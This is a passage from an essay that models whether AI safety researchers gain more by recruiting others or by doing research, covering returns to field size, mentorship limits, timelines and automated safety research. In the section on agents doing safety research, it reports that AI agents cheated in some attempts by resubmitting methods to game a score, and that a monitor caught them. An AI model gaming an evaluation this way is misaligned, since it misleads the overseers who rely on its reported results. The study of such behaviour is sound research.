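Nobody has measured η for AI safety. The nearest evidence comes from economists who study how research leads to growth. Many of them use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write as

(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ.

Here A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more people do research at the same time. When λ is below 1, they duplicate one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

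Only λ corresponds to η. Rearranging the equation shows that A^β rises at a rate proportional to I^λ, so the final level of technology depends only on the sum of I^λ over the years. Easy ideas run out as research accumulates, whether the recruiter or her recruit does it, so β doesn't affect her choice between recruiting and doing research herself.

The best-known finding in this literature is therefore easy to misread as evidence of a very low η. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) showed that the research effort behind computer chips grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. It also estimated that research effort across the US economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. But the paper set λ to 1 and attributed the whole decline in research productivity to β.

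The same history fits other values of λ. Under steady growth, technology grows at λ/β times the rate of research effort, so long-run trends determine only the ratio. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a λ of 3/4 and lowers the estimate of β for the US economy from 3.1 to 2.4 to keep the ratio about the same. Chan and colleagues also report λ/β for AI research, citing central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. A ratio above 1 means that fully automated research would speed itself up, but the ratio can exceed 1 even when a great deal of work is duplicated. For instance, a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.3 give 1.33.

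Bloom and colleagues had two reasons for setting the exponent, λ, to 1. They measured research effort by dividing spending by wages, so less talented researchers, who earn less, already counted for less. They also expected duplication to be worse if research doubled within a year than if it grew gradually. Neither reason applies well to AI safety. McAleese counts people without adjusting for talent, and the field has grown by at least 20% a year, compared with 4.3% a year for US research effort since the 1930s. Both differences suggest a lower λ for AI safety than for the economy. But Bloom and colleagues also say there is no consensus on λ, and cite a suggestion that it could exceed 1 because researchers benefit from being part of a larger network.

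Estimates of λ have been low. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. Estimates tended to be higher when studies measured labour, the relevant input here, and there were some signs of publication bias. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, cites an estimate by Erdil and colleagues of about 0.4 for people working on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good data. Erdil and colleagues warn that often no measure of research effort predicts progress much better than assuming that λ is zero.

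Counting papers gives a much higher exponent. In *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2017) compared subfields of different sizes and found that the number of papers rose slightly faster than the number of authors. The exponent was 1.01 in economics, 1.04 in physics and 1.07 in mathematics. Excluding papers with more than ten authors raised the physics exponent to 1.09. But when they counted each author once for every paper she appeared on, all the exponents fell below 1. Papers are also a poor measure of progress, since two teams that duplicate each other's work may each publish a paper.

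The table puts these values into the break-even formula, with g = 0.2.

| Source of the exponent | η | Horizon if b = 0.5 | Horizon if b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and authors, Dong and colleagues | 1.01–1.09 | 3.1–3.2 years | 5.7–6.1 years |
| Value assumed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 3.5 years | 7.6 years |
| Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues | 0.4 | 4.1 years | 23 years |
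| Average estimate, Sequeira and Neves | 0.2 | 4.6 years | never |

None of these settings is much like a field of about a thousand people. Everyone who works on Stockfish is improving the same program, so they probably get in one another's way more than people spread across interpretability, security and policy do. New AI models also keep creating new problems to study. A value between 0.4 and 0.8 seems plausible for AI safety, but that range is a judgement. Any single value would be too, including the one Cook and Corlouer chose for their model. The uncertainty matters little to a recruiter who gains half a researcher a year, because the whole range of estimates changes her horizon by only a year and a half. But for one who gains a quarter of a researcher a year, where the true value falls in that range determines whether recruiting is worthwhile at all.

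### If more people will work on the problem later

Returns can also diminish with the total amount of work done by the time a risk arrives, rather than with the number of people working at once. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses a model of this kind to argue that early work is worth more, other things being equal, because returns diminish, the risk may arrive sooner or later, and more people are expected to work on it later. If AI comes soon, only those already in the field will have had time to prepare for it.

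In this model, nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Suppose solving it could take anywhere from 1,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years then adds about 33 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000. The value of one more researcher-year is therefore proportional to 1/x, where x is the total number of researcher-years everyone will have put in by the time they need a solution.

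Cotton-Barratt used this rule to compare work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (S) with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (L). In the first version of the model, today's work has no effect on how much others do later, and the value of work on S relative to work on L is

p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be, and r is the total work that the problem will have received. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the ratios between the scenarios, with medians of 0.22 for p, 1.5 for n and 10 for r. The product is 3.3, so by these estimates work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was much less likely.

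The second version assumes that work attracts more work. A 1% increase in the total work done on a problem keeps that total 1% higher from then on, and under the 1/x rule the increase is worth the same whenever AI arrives. The value of extra work therefore depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that L had received three times as much as S. Since the relevance of today's work no longer affects the result, the value of work on S relative to L is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on L is now about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the two versions to err in opposite directions and thought continued exponential growth was probably unrealistic. He concluded that work on L was useful mainly for attracting attention and further work.

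The estimates varied so much that the conclusion is weak. The first version's ratio would be 0.12 with the lowest estimate of each quantity and 153 with the highest. The probabilities also date from 2015. At even odds, the two versions give ratios of 15 and 3, so both still favour the early scenario, although the other estimates would need updating too.

This argument doesn't lengthen the break-even horizon when the date is known. If only the total number of researcher-years matters, one in the final year adds as much as one now. Early work has an advantage because nobody knows the date. If it comes soon, the total will be small, so each researcher-year will be worth a lot, and recruits still in training will have contributed nothing.

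### What a ceiling does to growth

Fields also stop growing. The standard way to model this is the logistic curve,

dN/dt = qN(1 − N/K),

where K is the largest size the field can reach and q is the growth rate it would have with unlimited room. Growth slows as N approaches K and then stops.

Suppose a field of 1,000 people has a ceiling of 5,000 and a q of 0.25, so it is now growing at a rate of 0.2. The table compares it with a field that keeps growing at 0.2 forever. The last two columns show how many researcher-years one extra person today adds, including her own work and that of everyone who joins as a result. These figures assume that all growth comes from people already in the field.

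| Years from now | Size without a ceiling | Size with a ceiling | Researcher-years added without a ceiling | Researcher-years added with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,700 | 2,300 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 7,400 | 3,800 | 32 | 14 |
| 20 | 55,000 | 4,900 | 268 | 19 |

If the field's size has a ceiling, an extra person mostly brings growth forward, as Tomasik objected to Wage. After about five and a half years the field has 1.6 more people because of her, but after twenty years it has only 0.2 more, because she and her recruits fill places that others would have taken. These numbers depend on assumed values. A growth record can't show where the real ceiling is, because after two years a field with a ceiling and one without differ by only about 2%, far less than the error in any headcount of AI safety.

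A ceiling on the field's size also limits crowding. Recruiting never broke even at b = 0.25 and η = 0.3 because the field kept growing forever and each recruit's work kept losing value. If the field levels off at 5,000 people, recruiting breaks even after about 13.5 years, provided that recruits don't displace anyone.

In some models, the subject itself limits how far a field can grow. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) describes a field in which papers attract new scientists, others leave, and the supply of unsolved problems can run out. AI safety seems unlikely to run out of problems soon. It is more likely to run short of mentors, jobs, money or ways to identify good applicants.

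### Places, mentors and jobs

Applicants are plentiful. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, or about 17 applicants per offer. The ratio across the field is lower, because people apply to several programmes. An automated screen for minimum standards removed only 10% of applicants, and later scoring removed most of the rest. Mentors ranked 189 people as possible fellows, 63 of whom were put on a waiting list, so MATS could perhaps have taken 50% more fellows from the people its mentors had ranked. It is hard to say how many of the other 2,000 would have done well, because mentors with one or two places have little reason to rank a long list.

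The number of mentors at MATS has grown faster than the number of fellows. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, or more than four fellows per mentor. By summer 2026 it had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. This is evidence against a general shortage of people willing to mentor, but mentors' time could still be scarce, since each now takes far fewer fellows. Competition for places also varies by track. About 6% of applicants to the empirical research track received an offer, compared with 4% for policy and strategy and 2% for compute infrastructure. The low rate for policy is consistent with the shortage of governance mentors that MATS reported in 2023, but applicants could choose several tracks, so the comparison is rough.

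Mentors are also an unusual limit, because the field produces them. If a fixed share of researchers are willing to mentor, the number of places grows with the field and has no ceiling. Programmes can expand in other ways too. For example, MATS has moved to three fellowships a year to train more people.

Selecting people is hard at any scale. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection process and found that information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. In three cohorts, a coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. A programme that rejects 94% of applicants on such weak evidence must be turning away many who would have done well. However, growth hasn't visibly lowered standards. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, although mentors may have judged fellows against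 one another.

The number of jobs may be the tighter limit on growth. Most MATS alumni who finished before 2025 found work in the field, but programmes now expect to train far more fellows than the field would need to keep growing at 40% a year. Funding limits the number of jobs. At $150,000 each, 5,000 researchers would cost $750 million a year, five times what Bergal's team gave away in 2025, although companies and governments would pay many of them.

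This affects which kinds of field-building are worth doing. Where places are full, attracting another applicant mostly changes who gets in, so b is close to zero unless she is much better than the person she displaces. Someone who creates a place, by mentoring, managing or starting an organisation that can hire, may have a much higher b.

### Groups that are too small

Returns can also increase with size. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that economies of scale outweigh diminishing returns while an organisation is small, so the fifth employee may easily achieve more than the fourth.

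Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, tested a similar idea on the results of Britain's 2008 assessment of university research. Among 45 groups in applied mathematics, research quality per person rose with group size up to about 12.5 people, then almost levelled off. They attribute the rise to people improving one another's work, and the levelling off to limits on how many colleagues each person can work with closely. Six people form 15 pairs and twelve form 66, so possible collaborations soon outnumber those people can maintain.

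They put a group's critical mass at 6.2 people in applied mathematics and 12.7 in physics, which is half the size where the gains level off. Once a group passes its critical mass, a new member adds more to total output by joining it than by joining a large group. Below that size, she adds more by joining the large group, because a very small group has too few people for her to help.

Good groups attract staff and funding, so quality may partly drive size, though Kenna and Berche don't think this is the main reason the two are linked. *Academic research groups* (2015), which builds on the same theory, acknowledges that several citation analyses found no sign of a critical mass. A critical mass is plausible for small teams, but the exact thresholds shouldn't be taken too seriously.

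Something similar may happen across whole fields. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) reports that co-authorship links grew faster than the number of authors in virtually every field studied. The exception was cold fusion, which never became an established science. This growth in links is what one would expect if newcomers make existing researchers more productive, though more links don't guarantee better research.

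AI safety could have increasing and diminishing returns at the same time. The 67 active technical organisations on McAleese's list have an average of nine staff, which is above critical mass by the standards of applied mathematics but below it by those of physics. A recruit might duplicate work in a crowded subject, or might make a team of five viable. Control, with only nine papers at the main conferences since 2019, may still be small enough for each newcomer to make the next one more useful.

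When η is above 1, growth that the recruiter doesn't cause strengthens the case for recruiting, because her recruits will join a field in which each person achieves more. With g = 0.2 and η = 1.3, the base-case horizon falls from 3.2 years to 3.0, and at b = 0.25 it falls from 6.1 years to 5.1.

Increasing returns also make it harder to judge recruits one at a time. *Concave and convex altruism* points out that simple rules, such as favouring whatever is most neglected, can fail when returns increase. If ten recruiters each send one person to a different neglected subject, those ten recruits may achieve very little, but they could establish one of the subjects if they all worked on it together. A recruiter acting alone might rightly conclude that the first person isn't worth recruiting, even if recruiting all ten would be worthwhile.

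## Whether a year of research is worth more now or later

The value of a researcher-year depends on when the work is done, even in a field that never grows. Ten years ago, researchers had no modern AI models on which to test safety methods, and ten years from now AI systems may run those tests themselves.

Suppose a year of work done t years from now is worth e^(vt) times as much as a year of work today. If v is 0.3, work gains about 35% in value every year and is worth two and a half times as much in three years. The break-even horizon then solves

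b·e^(vL)·(e^((v − a)(T − L)) − 1)/(v − a) = 1,

and in the base case it falls from 3.2 years to 2.3. The recruiter gives up a year of work at today's value, and her recruits pay it back in years that are worth more. Rising value offsets attrition. At v = 0.1 the two cancel out, and the formula becomes b·e^(vL)·(T − L) = 1.

| Rate of change in value (v) | Value of a year's work three years from now | Horizon if b = 0.5 | Horizon if b = 0.25 |
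|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.4 | never | never |
| −0.2 | 0.55 | 5.4 years | never |
| −0.1 | 0.74 | 3.9 years | 11.8 years |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 years | 6.1 years |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 2.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.69 | 8 | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |

A negative v means that work loses value as time passes, so the recruiter gives up a year of work now for several later years that are each worth less. Crowding has the same effect, and the two add up. In a field growing at 0.2 with a returns exponent of 0.7, crowding alone is equivalent to a v of −0.06. In the base case, recruiting never breaks even if v is below about −0.28, the rate at which work loses roughly a quarter of its value every year.

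Any value of v for AI safety is a guess, and people disagree even about whether it is positive.

### Ord's case for growing first

Ord's 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, describes five effects that make work worth more at one time than another. One of them, which he calls nearsightedness, favours waiting. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer may later find that another risk mattered more, that policy would have helped more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. People can see a threat more clearly when it is close, so they waste less effort on it.

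The other four effects favour starting early. Course setting means working out whether the field is heading in the right direction, and a correction does more good the sooner it comes. Self-improvement covers education, better management and anything else that makes a person or organisation permanently more capable. Growth includes investing money and recruiting people. Serial depth concerns work that must be done in stages, such as building a skyscraper floor by floor. Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

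He concluded that people should spend the following decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks for later decades. He thought it quite plausible that research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that growth work was worth ten times as much as it would be later. He wrote that an hour of early movement-building could very well produce a hundred hours of later work.

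Ord's guess about research, a tenfold rise over 30 years, implies a v of only 0.08, which shortens the base-case horizon from 3.2 years to 2.9. The effect is much larger for somebody with 30 years left, for whom a year of recruiting would return about 12 researcher-years at today's value, compared with 4.7 if v were zero.

Ord did want some early research, to find out whether the risk was real, win academic credibility and give a young movement something concrete to show people. He valued it mainly for its effect on course setting and growth.

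### The same advice with only years left

The decade Ord had in mind ended in 2024, so the move towards direct work is due even on his schedule. He relied on a survey of experts whose median estimate was an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, now only 14 years away. If transformative AI is three or five years away, most of his reasons for waiting no longer apply.

Short timelines reduce the value of growth most. With five years left, a year of recruiting in the base case yields about 1.6 researcher-years, far less than a hundredfold return. Self-improvement also has to bring benefits quickly. A researcher who becomes a fifth more productive after a year of study needs another five years of work to make up the time, whereas a week spent learning a new tool may be made up within months. Course setting keeps more of its value because a team can drop a bad project in a week. Serial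 depth becomes urgent because anything that takes four years has to start now to finish in time.

Nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait when the threat is close, but the models that researchers study still change every few months. Ord also notes that nearsightedness affects flexible resources less than specific research. A recruit is a flexible resource because she can choose her project after training, when more is known. This is a good argument for a positive v even on a short timeline, provided her training doesn't tie her to a method that will soon be outdated.

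Twelve years after the essay appeared, the Effective Altruism Forum featured its copy of the Global Priorities Project version and asked readers whether the movement had divided its resources well. One reader thought people had several times pulled talent and money out of efforts that were growing well. Another felt that people with short timelines dominated the discussion more than their arguments justified. If timelines turn out to be long, Ord's original advice will have stayed right for longer than many people in AI safety now assume.

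### Agents that do safety research

The main reason to expect later work to be worth more is that each researcher may soon direct many AI agents. Anthropic has tested how well agents running on its own Claude models do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with prompts meant to bypass safety training.

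Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and sent it to a separate program that scored it on three to five public benchmarks. The agent then looked at what had worked for the others and tried again. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or training on benchmark data, and the scoring program rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

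According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between each model's original score and a perfect one. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Excluding GPUs, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, less than a researcher earned in one hour.

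The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted one idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly luck. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better with more time and a stronger incentive. For deception, Anthropic compares its agents, which closed 85% of the gap, with six human proposals, which closed 20% on average. But the best of those proposals did much better than the average, and the agents' best method beat it by only 20%.

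Another result is less favorable to recruiting. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets performed about equally well, so an experienced person's suggestion of where to start made no measurable difference. There is little reason to expect that a newcomer's suggestion would have done better. Human ideas may still have helped in both sets, because all the agents had read the published literature.

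The team also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the same ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only these ten faults, and the team didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

In all of this research, the agents had a score to improve, and the paper warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to check. Its title is also more cautious than the title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. A monitor caught the cheating, but the agents weren't trying very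 hard to hide it.

### What people would still do

In that study, people still chose the faults and the benchmarks. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also found that agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem. But it describes alignment progress as limited by the number of human researchers, because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If agents take over the well-specified work, each person can pursue more of those directions.

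Some of the remaining work is very hard to hand over to AI agents. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that many important research tasks have no clear test of success and that human judgement about them is unreliable. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous AI system to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they have to decide how much they can conclude from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. If several studies share the same mistaken assumption, combining them produces false confidence. Training agents to win human approval makes this worse, because the errors that remain are those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

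Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make most of these judgements in the early stages of automation. Later, they expect human researchers to act more like a funding body reviewing its grantees' work. That could make a few good judges extremely valuable, but it doesn't obviously require a large field.

The essay *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two ways human and AI work might combine. In the additive model, a problem needs a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. AI will eventually do most of it, so human research today seems to matter little. But a recruit's research would matter just as little, so this gives the researcher no reason to prefer recruiting over doing research.

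In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the work of AI agents, and people who understand the problem better get more out of the agents. If the number of agents that one person could usefully direct doubled every year, v would be 0.69 and the base-case horizon would fall to 1.8 years. The essay uses this model to argue for doing research now, since experience gained today could be worth ten times as much later. This is a fair point that the break-even formula leaves out. If a year of research made the recruiter 10% more productive from then on, and a year of recruiting taught her nothing, her horizon at v = 0 would rise from 3.2 years to 4.1.

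One commenter doubted that human supervisors would limit progress for long. The commenter expected the real constraint to be whether anyone could safely use the most powerful models at all, and so favoured developing ways to monitor and check them. This advice seems sound on a short timeline, because such work has to come before the large-scale use of AIs as researchers and loses most of its value if it comes late.

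### Crunch time

Ajeya Cotra, who used to lead technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, calls such a period crunch time. It starts when AI has automated most of the research into making better AI. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in October 2025, she suggested that there might then be only six, 12 or 18 months before AI became vastly more capable than people.

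Her plan, as she explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast, is to use that time to move as much AI labour as possible from making AI more powerful to protecting people from it. These AIs would work on alignment, on finding and fixing security flaws, and on defences against engineered diseases. She says the leading companies' safety plans all contain some version of this idea. She thinks it would most likely fail because the companies wouldn't commit enough to it. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 brilliant researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety.

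Crunch time could make trained people exceptionally valuable, because somebody has to decide what the AI agents should do. But a recruit who needs a year of training and joins at the start of a 12-month crunch would contribute nothing to it. Recruits would also compete for funding with agents that cost a few dollars an hour. Cotra said that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on salaries and that most of the money might eventually go on AI labour instead.

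More agents can't speed up everything. Cotra gives the example of a theoretical problem that takes three or four insights, each depending on the one before. A hundred agents may find the first insight sooner, but nobody can start on the second until they do. Epoch AI argues more generally that research progress depends on whichever is scarcer, effort or the means of dividing and coordinating it. Better ways of running teams of agents would relax that limit without removing it. Chen and colleagues expect safety research to face a similar limit. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but some faults may appear only when a model has been working for days.

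If a problem has four steps and each takes at least a year, work on it must begin at least four years before the end. With exactly four years left, only people who are already trained can do the first step, although a recruit could help with the later ones. The first step loses all its value if it starts any later, so v is sharply negative for this kind of work.

Cotra therefore recommends that people start now on work that takes a long time and will be hard for AI to speed up. Her examples include building factories and stockpiles of protective equipment, and making the idea of a US–China agreement to slow AI familiar enough for politicians to consider it. Recruiting someone who will train for a year and then start a five-year project is a poor investment on a five-year timeline, even if she is very good at the work.

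### When people stop adding much

Human researchers may stop contributing much before transformative AI arrives. If so, the break-even formula should use that earlier date as its horizon in place of T. Suppose transformative AI is six years away but human research will be useful for only three. In the base case, a year of recruiting then returns 0.91 researcher-years, slightly less than the year of direct work it replaces, so direct work is the better choice.

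The margin is narrow, and recruiting would come out slightly ahead if people kept even a tenth of their usefulness during the last three years. It would also come out ahead if v were 0.3 until the cut-off, returning about 1.7 researcher-years at today's value. But if v were zero, a recruiter who gains a quarter of a researcher a year would return only 0.45 researcher-years.

Events in the final year alone can determine whether a year of research is worth more now or later. With three years left, a recruit's second and last year of work may fall in crunch time.

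| Value of work in the final year, compared with today | Return on a year of recruiting, with three years left |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because AI does it all | 0.5 |
| The same | 0.9 |
| Five times as much, because each person directs many agents | 2.6 |

Two people can therefore agree on every number in the base case, and that AI will transform safety research in two years, and still give a new graduate opposite advice. A slowdown in AI development would help the recruiter if it prolonged the period when people and AI systems work well together. Cotra would like to stretch that period from one year to ten or more.

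### Junior and senior recruits

People will probably stop adding much at different times, depending on the work they do. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, the alignment researcher David Demitri Africa (2026) divides the work by how easy it is to specify and check. Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified work, such as running a defined experiment, within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. Turning a vague worry into a precise question, and judging which questions matter, would stay with people for at least 18 months. Africa therefore advises the field to stop funding people mainly to implement other people's ideas and to spend heavily on senior researchers with good judgement.

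These dates are uncertain. Africa expected mathematical work to lag behind experimental work by perhaps 6 to 12 months, but also reported that the top score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, had risen from about 10% to 37.5% in a few months. Those problems have definite answers, so the rise is weak evidence about whether AI can choose good questions. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about claiming that any skill is safe for 18 months, and Africa also warned of sudden jumps.

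Employers expect a similar shift. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical safety. They still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established agenda, but expected to need fewer junior staff for this work within two to five years. Experienced engineers were already getting more out of AI tools because they noticed badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted and others then had to rewrite. These are impressions from interviews, and MATS Research hadn't formally checked how accurate its 2024 predictions were.

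The interviews also showed that organisations with money to hire often couldn't take on juniors, because they had too few senior people to supervise them. An experienced recruit who can supervise may therefore open up places for several others. Such recruits are probably harder to find, though, since they already have good careers.

The table compares a junior recruit from the base case with a senior one who takes five years of field-building to find instead of two, starts useful work after three months instead of a year, and is twice as productive. These values for the senior recruit are assumptions. The figures are the years of a typical researcher's work gained for each year of field-building.

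| How long recruits stay useful, counted from today | Junior recruits | Senior recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Three years for both | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Three years for juniors, six for seniors | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Six years for both | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Twenty years for both | 4.3 | 3.4 |

Senior recruits have little advantage on a short timeline unless they also stay useful for longer. If they do, recruiting them can still be worthwhile when the forecast timeline is too short to justify a graduate programme. On a twenty-year timeline, juniors are the better choice, even without counting the later work of those who become senior researchers.

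## When the arrival date is uncertain

The break-even horizons so far assume that the recruiter knows when transformative AI will arrive. In practice, she has a range of possible dates. She can calculate what a year of recruiting would return for each date, then average the results, weighting each by how likely its date is.

Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 3 years or in 15, and the base case holds. A year of recruiting yields about 0.9 researcher-years if AI arrives in 3 years and about 3.8 if it arrives in 15. The average is 2.3, which is more than the one year of research the recruiter gives up, so recruiting is the better choice, although there is an even chance that it will yield slightly less than research would have.

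She could lose a tenth of a researcher-year by recruiting or gain nearly three, so recruiting is the better choice even if the chance of the longer wait is only one in thirty. The result depends much more on the early date than on the exact odds. If that date is two years away instead of three, the chance of the longer wait must be at least 16% for recruiting to be worthwhile, and if it is one year away, at least 27%.

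### A rule for a constant hazard

Most forecasts cover many dates rather than two. The simplest way to model this is to assume a constant hazard rate, h, so that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. The mean wait is then 1/h years.

For a recruit to be doing useful work t years after she joins, three things must be true. She must have finished her training, which takes L years. She must still be in the field, which has a probability of e^(−a(t − L)). And transformative AI must not have arrived, which has a probability of e^(−ht). Multiplying these probabilities and adding up over all the years after training gives the average return on a year of recruiting:

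b·e^(−hL)/(a + h) researcher-years.

This exceeds the cost of 1 when

b·e^(−hL) > a + h.

The left side is the number of recruits who finish training in time. The right side is the rate at which their work ends, either because they leave or because AI arrives. In the base case the two sides are equal when h is about 0.28, which means a 24% chance of arrival within a year and a mean wait of about 3.6 years. The median wait is shorter, at 2.5 years, because a few long waits raise the mean.

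| Recruiting rate (b) | Break-even horizon if the date is known | Break-even mean wait if the hazard is constant | Median wait at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.1 years | 8.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 2.1 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 2 | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |

People usually state their timelines as medians, and it can be misleading to compare a median with the break-even horizon for a known date. If transformative AI were certain to arrive in 2.5 years, a year of recruiting would return only 0.7 researcher-years. With a constant hazard and the same median, the expected return is 1 researcher-year, because AI could arrive much later. For someone who recruits two people a year, the break-even median is shorter than the training period. AI would probably arrive before her recruits started work, but the work they could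 do if it arrived later is enough to make up for that.

### Why the rule never says stop

If the hazard rate is constant, the expected wait for transformative AI is the same after each year that passes without it. So if recruiting was worthwhile in the first year, it will be worthwhile in every later year, and a field that strictly followed this reasoning would keep recruiting and never do any research.

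Setting a date for the switch to research doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 per year, so the mean wait for AI is five years, and ignore the training delay. In the base case, a researcher who starts on research straight away completes 3.3 researcher-years on average. If she and her recruits spend five years recruiting first, the average rises to 9.1, and if they spend ten years, it rises to 24.6. Postponing the switch further always raises the average, so there is no best date, yet a field that postpones forever produces nothing. Under the ten-year plan, AI has an 86% chance of arriving before anyone has done any research.

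A rising hazard removes the flaw. If the rate starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.05 every year, recruiting stops being worthwhile after a little over two years, when the rate reaches about 0.16. This is well below the threshold of 0.28 because the hazard will keep rising during the recruits' careers.

With diminishing returns, the best plan includes some research, but it need not include a date to stop recruiting. With a returns exponent of 0.5, no training delay and a constant hazard, the best plan is to keep a fixed share of people on recruiting for as long as the field exists. That share is 80% at a hazard of 0.25, 60% at 0.3 and 20% at 0.4.

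The hazard could also fall. Some people think that AI will probably transform the world in the next few years, but that if it doesn't, something must be blocking progress and the wait could be long. Suppose the hazard is 0.5 for three years and 0.05 after that. A year of recruiting now returns 0.96 researcher-years, so research is slightly better. If AI hasn't transformed the world after three years, a year of recruiting then returns 3.2 researcher-years. Somebody with this forecast should do research first and recruit later, which is the opposite of the plan for a known date.

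New evidence changes the hazard too. A forecaster at AI Futures Project told a reader that if timelines start to look longer, the group might become less confident about the date, because its uncertainty would spread over more years. The group also projects slower growth in computing power and the research workforce in later years. A recruiter can respond to such news because she can stop at any time. Cook has tried to estimate the value of better information about the date.

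### Spread and long tails

Uncertainty about the date can strengthen or weaken the case for recruiting, depending on how the payoff grows with time. In the two-date example, the average wait is 9 years. A year of recruiting would yield 2.8 researcher-years if transformative AI were certain to arrive in 9 years, but it yields only 2.3 when the wait could be 3 or 15 years. Because people leave the field, six extra years add only 1.0 researcher-year, while six fewer years take away 1.8.

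If recruits only do research, a long tail of late arrival dates adds only limited support for recruiting, because one generation can't contribute more than 5 researcher-years in the base case, however long it has. For someone who believes that AI will arrive either within a year or not for many decades, recruiting makes sense only if they give the later outcome a probability of at least 20%.

Compounding changes this. The last column of the table assumes that each recruit also brings in 0.25 people a year from her third year on, without giving up any research, and that her recruits do the same. The other parameters keep their base-case values.

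| Years until transformative AI | Yield of a year's recruiting if recruits only do research | Yield if recruits also recruit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 129 |

With compounding, an even chance of arrival in 3 or 15 years yields more on average than certain arrival in 9, at 4.4 researcher-years against 3.7. Very late dates have a far larger effect. If the probabilities are 50% for 3 years, 40% for 15 and 10% for 50, the average yield is 16.5 researcher-years, and nearly four fifths of it comes from the 50-year case. Without compounding, the average would be 2.5.

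That last 10% is a poor reason to recruit. The figure of 129 assumes 50 years of unbroken growth, and a field with a limit on its size would never reach it. If 50 years remain, the field can also recruit most of those people later, when it has better evidence about the date.

### Forecasts in late 2026

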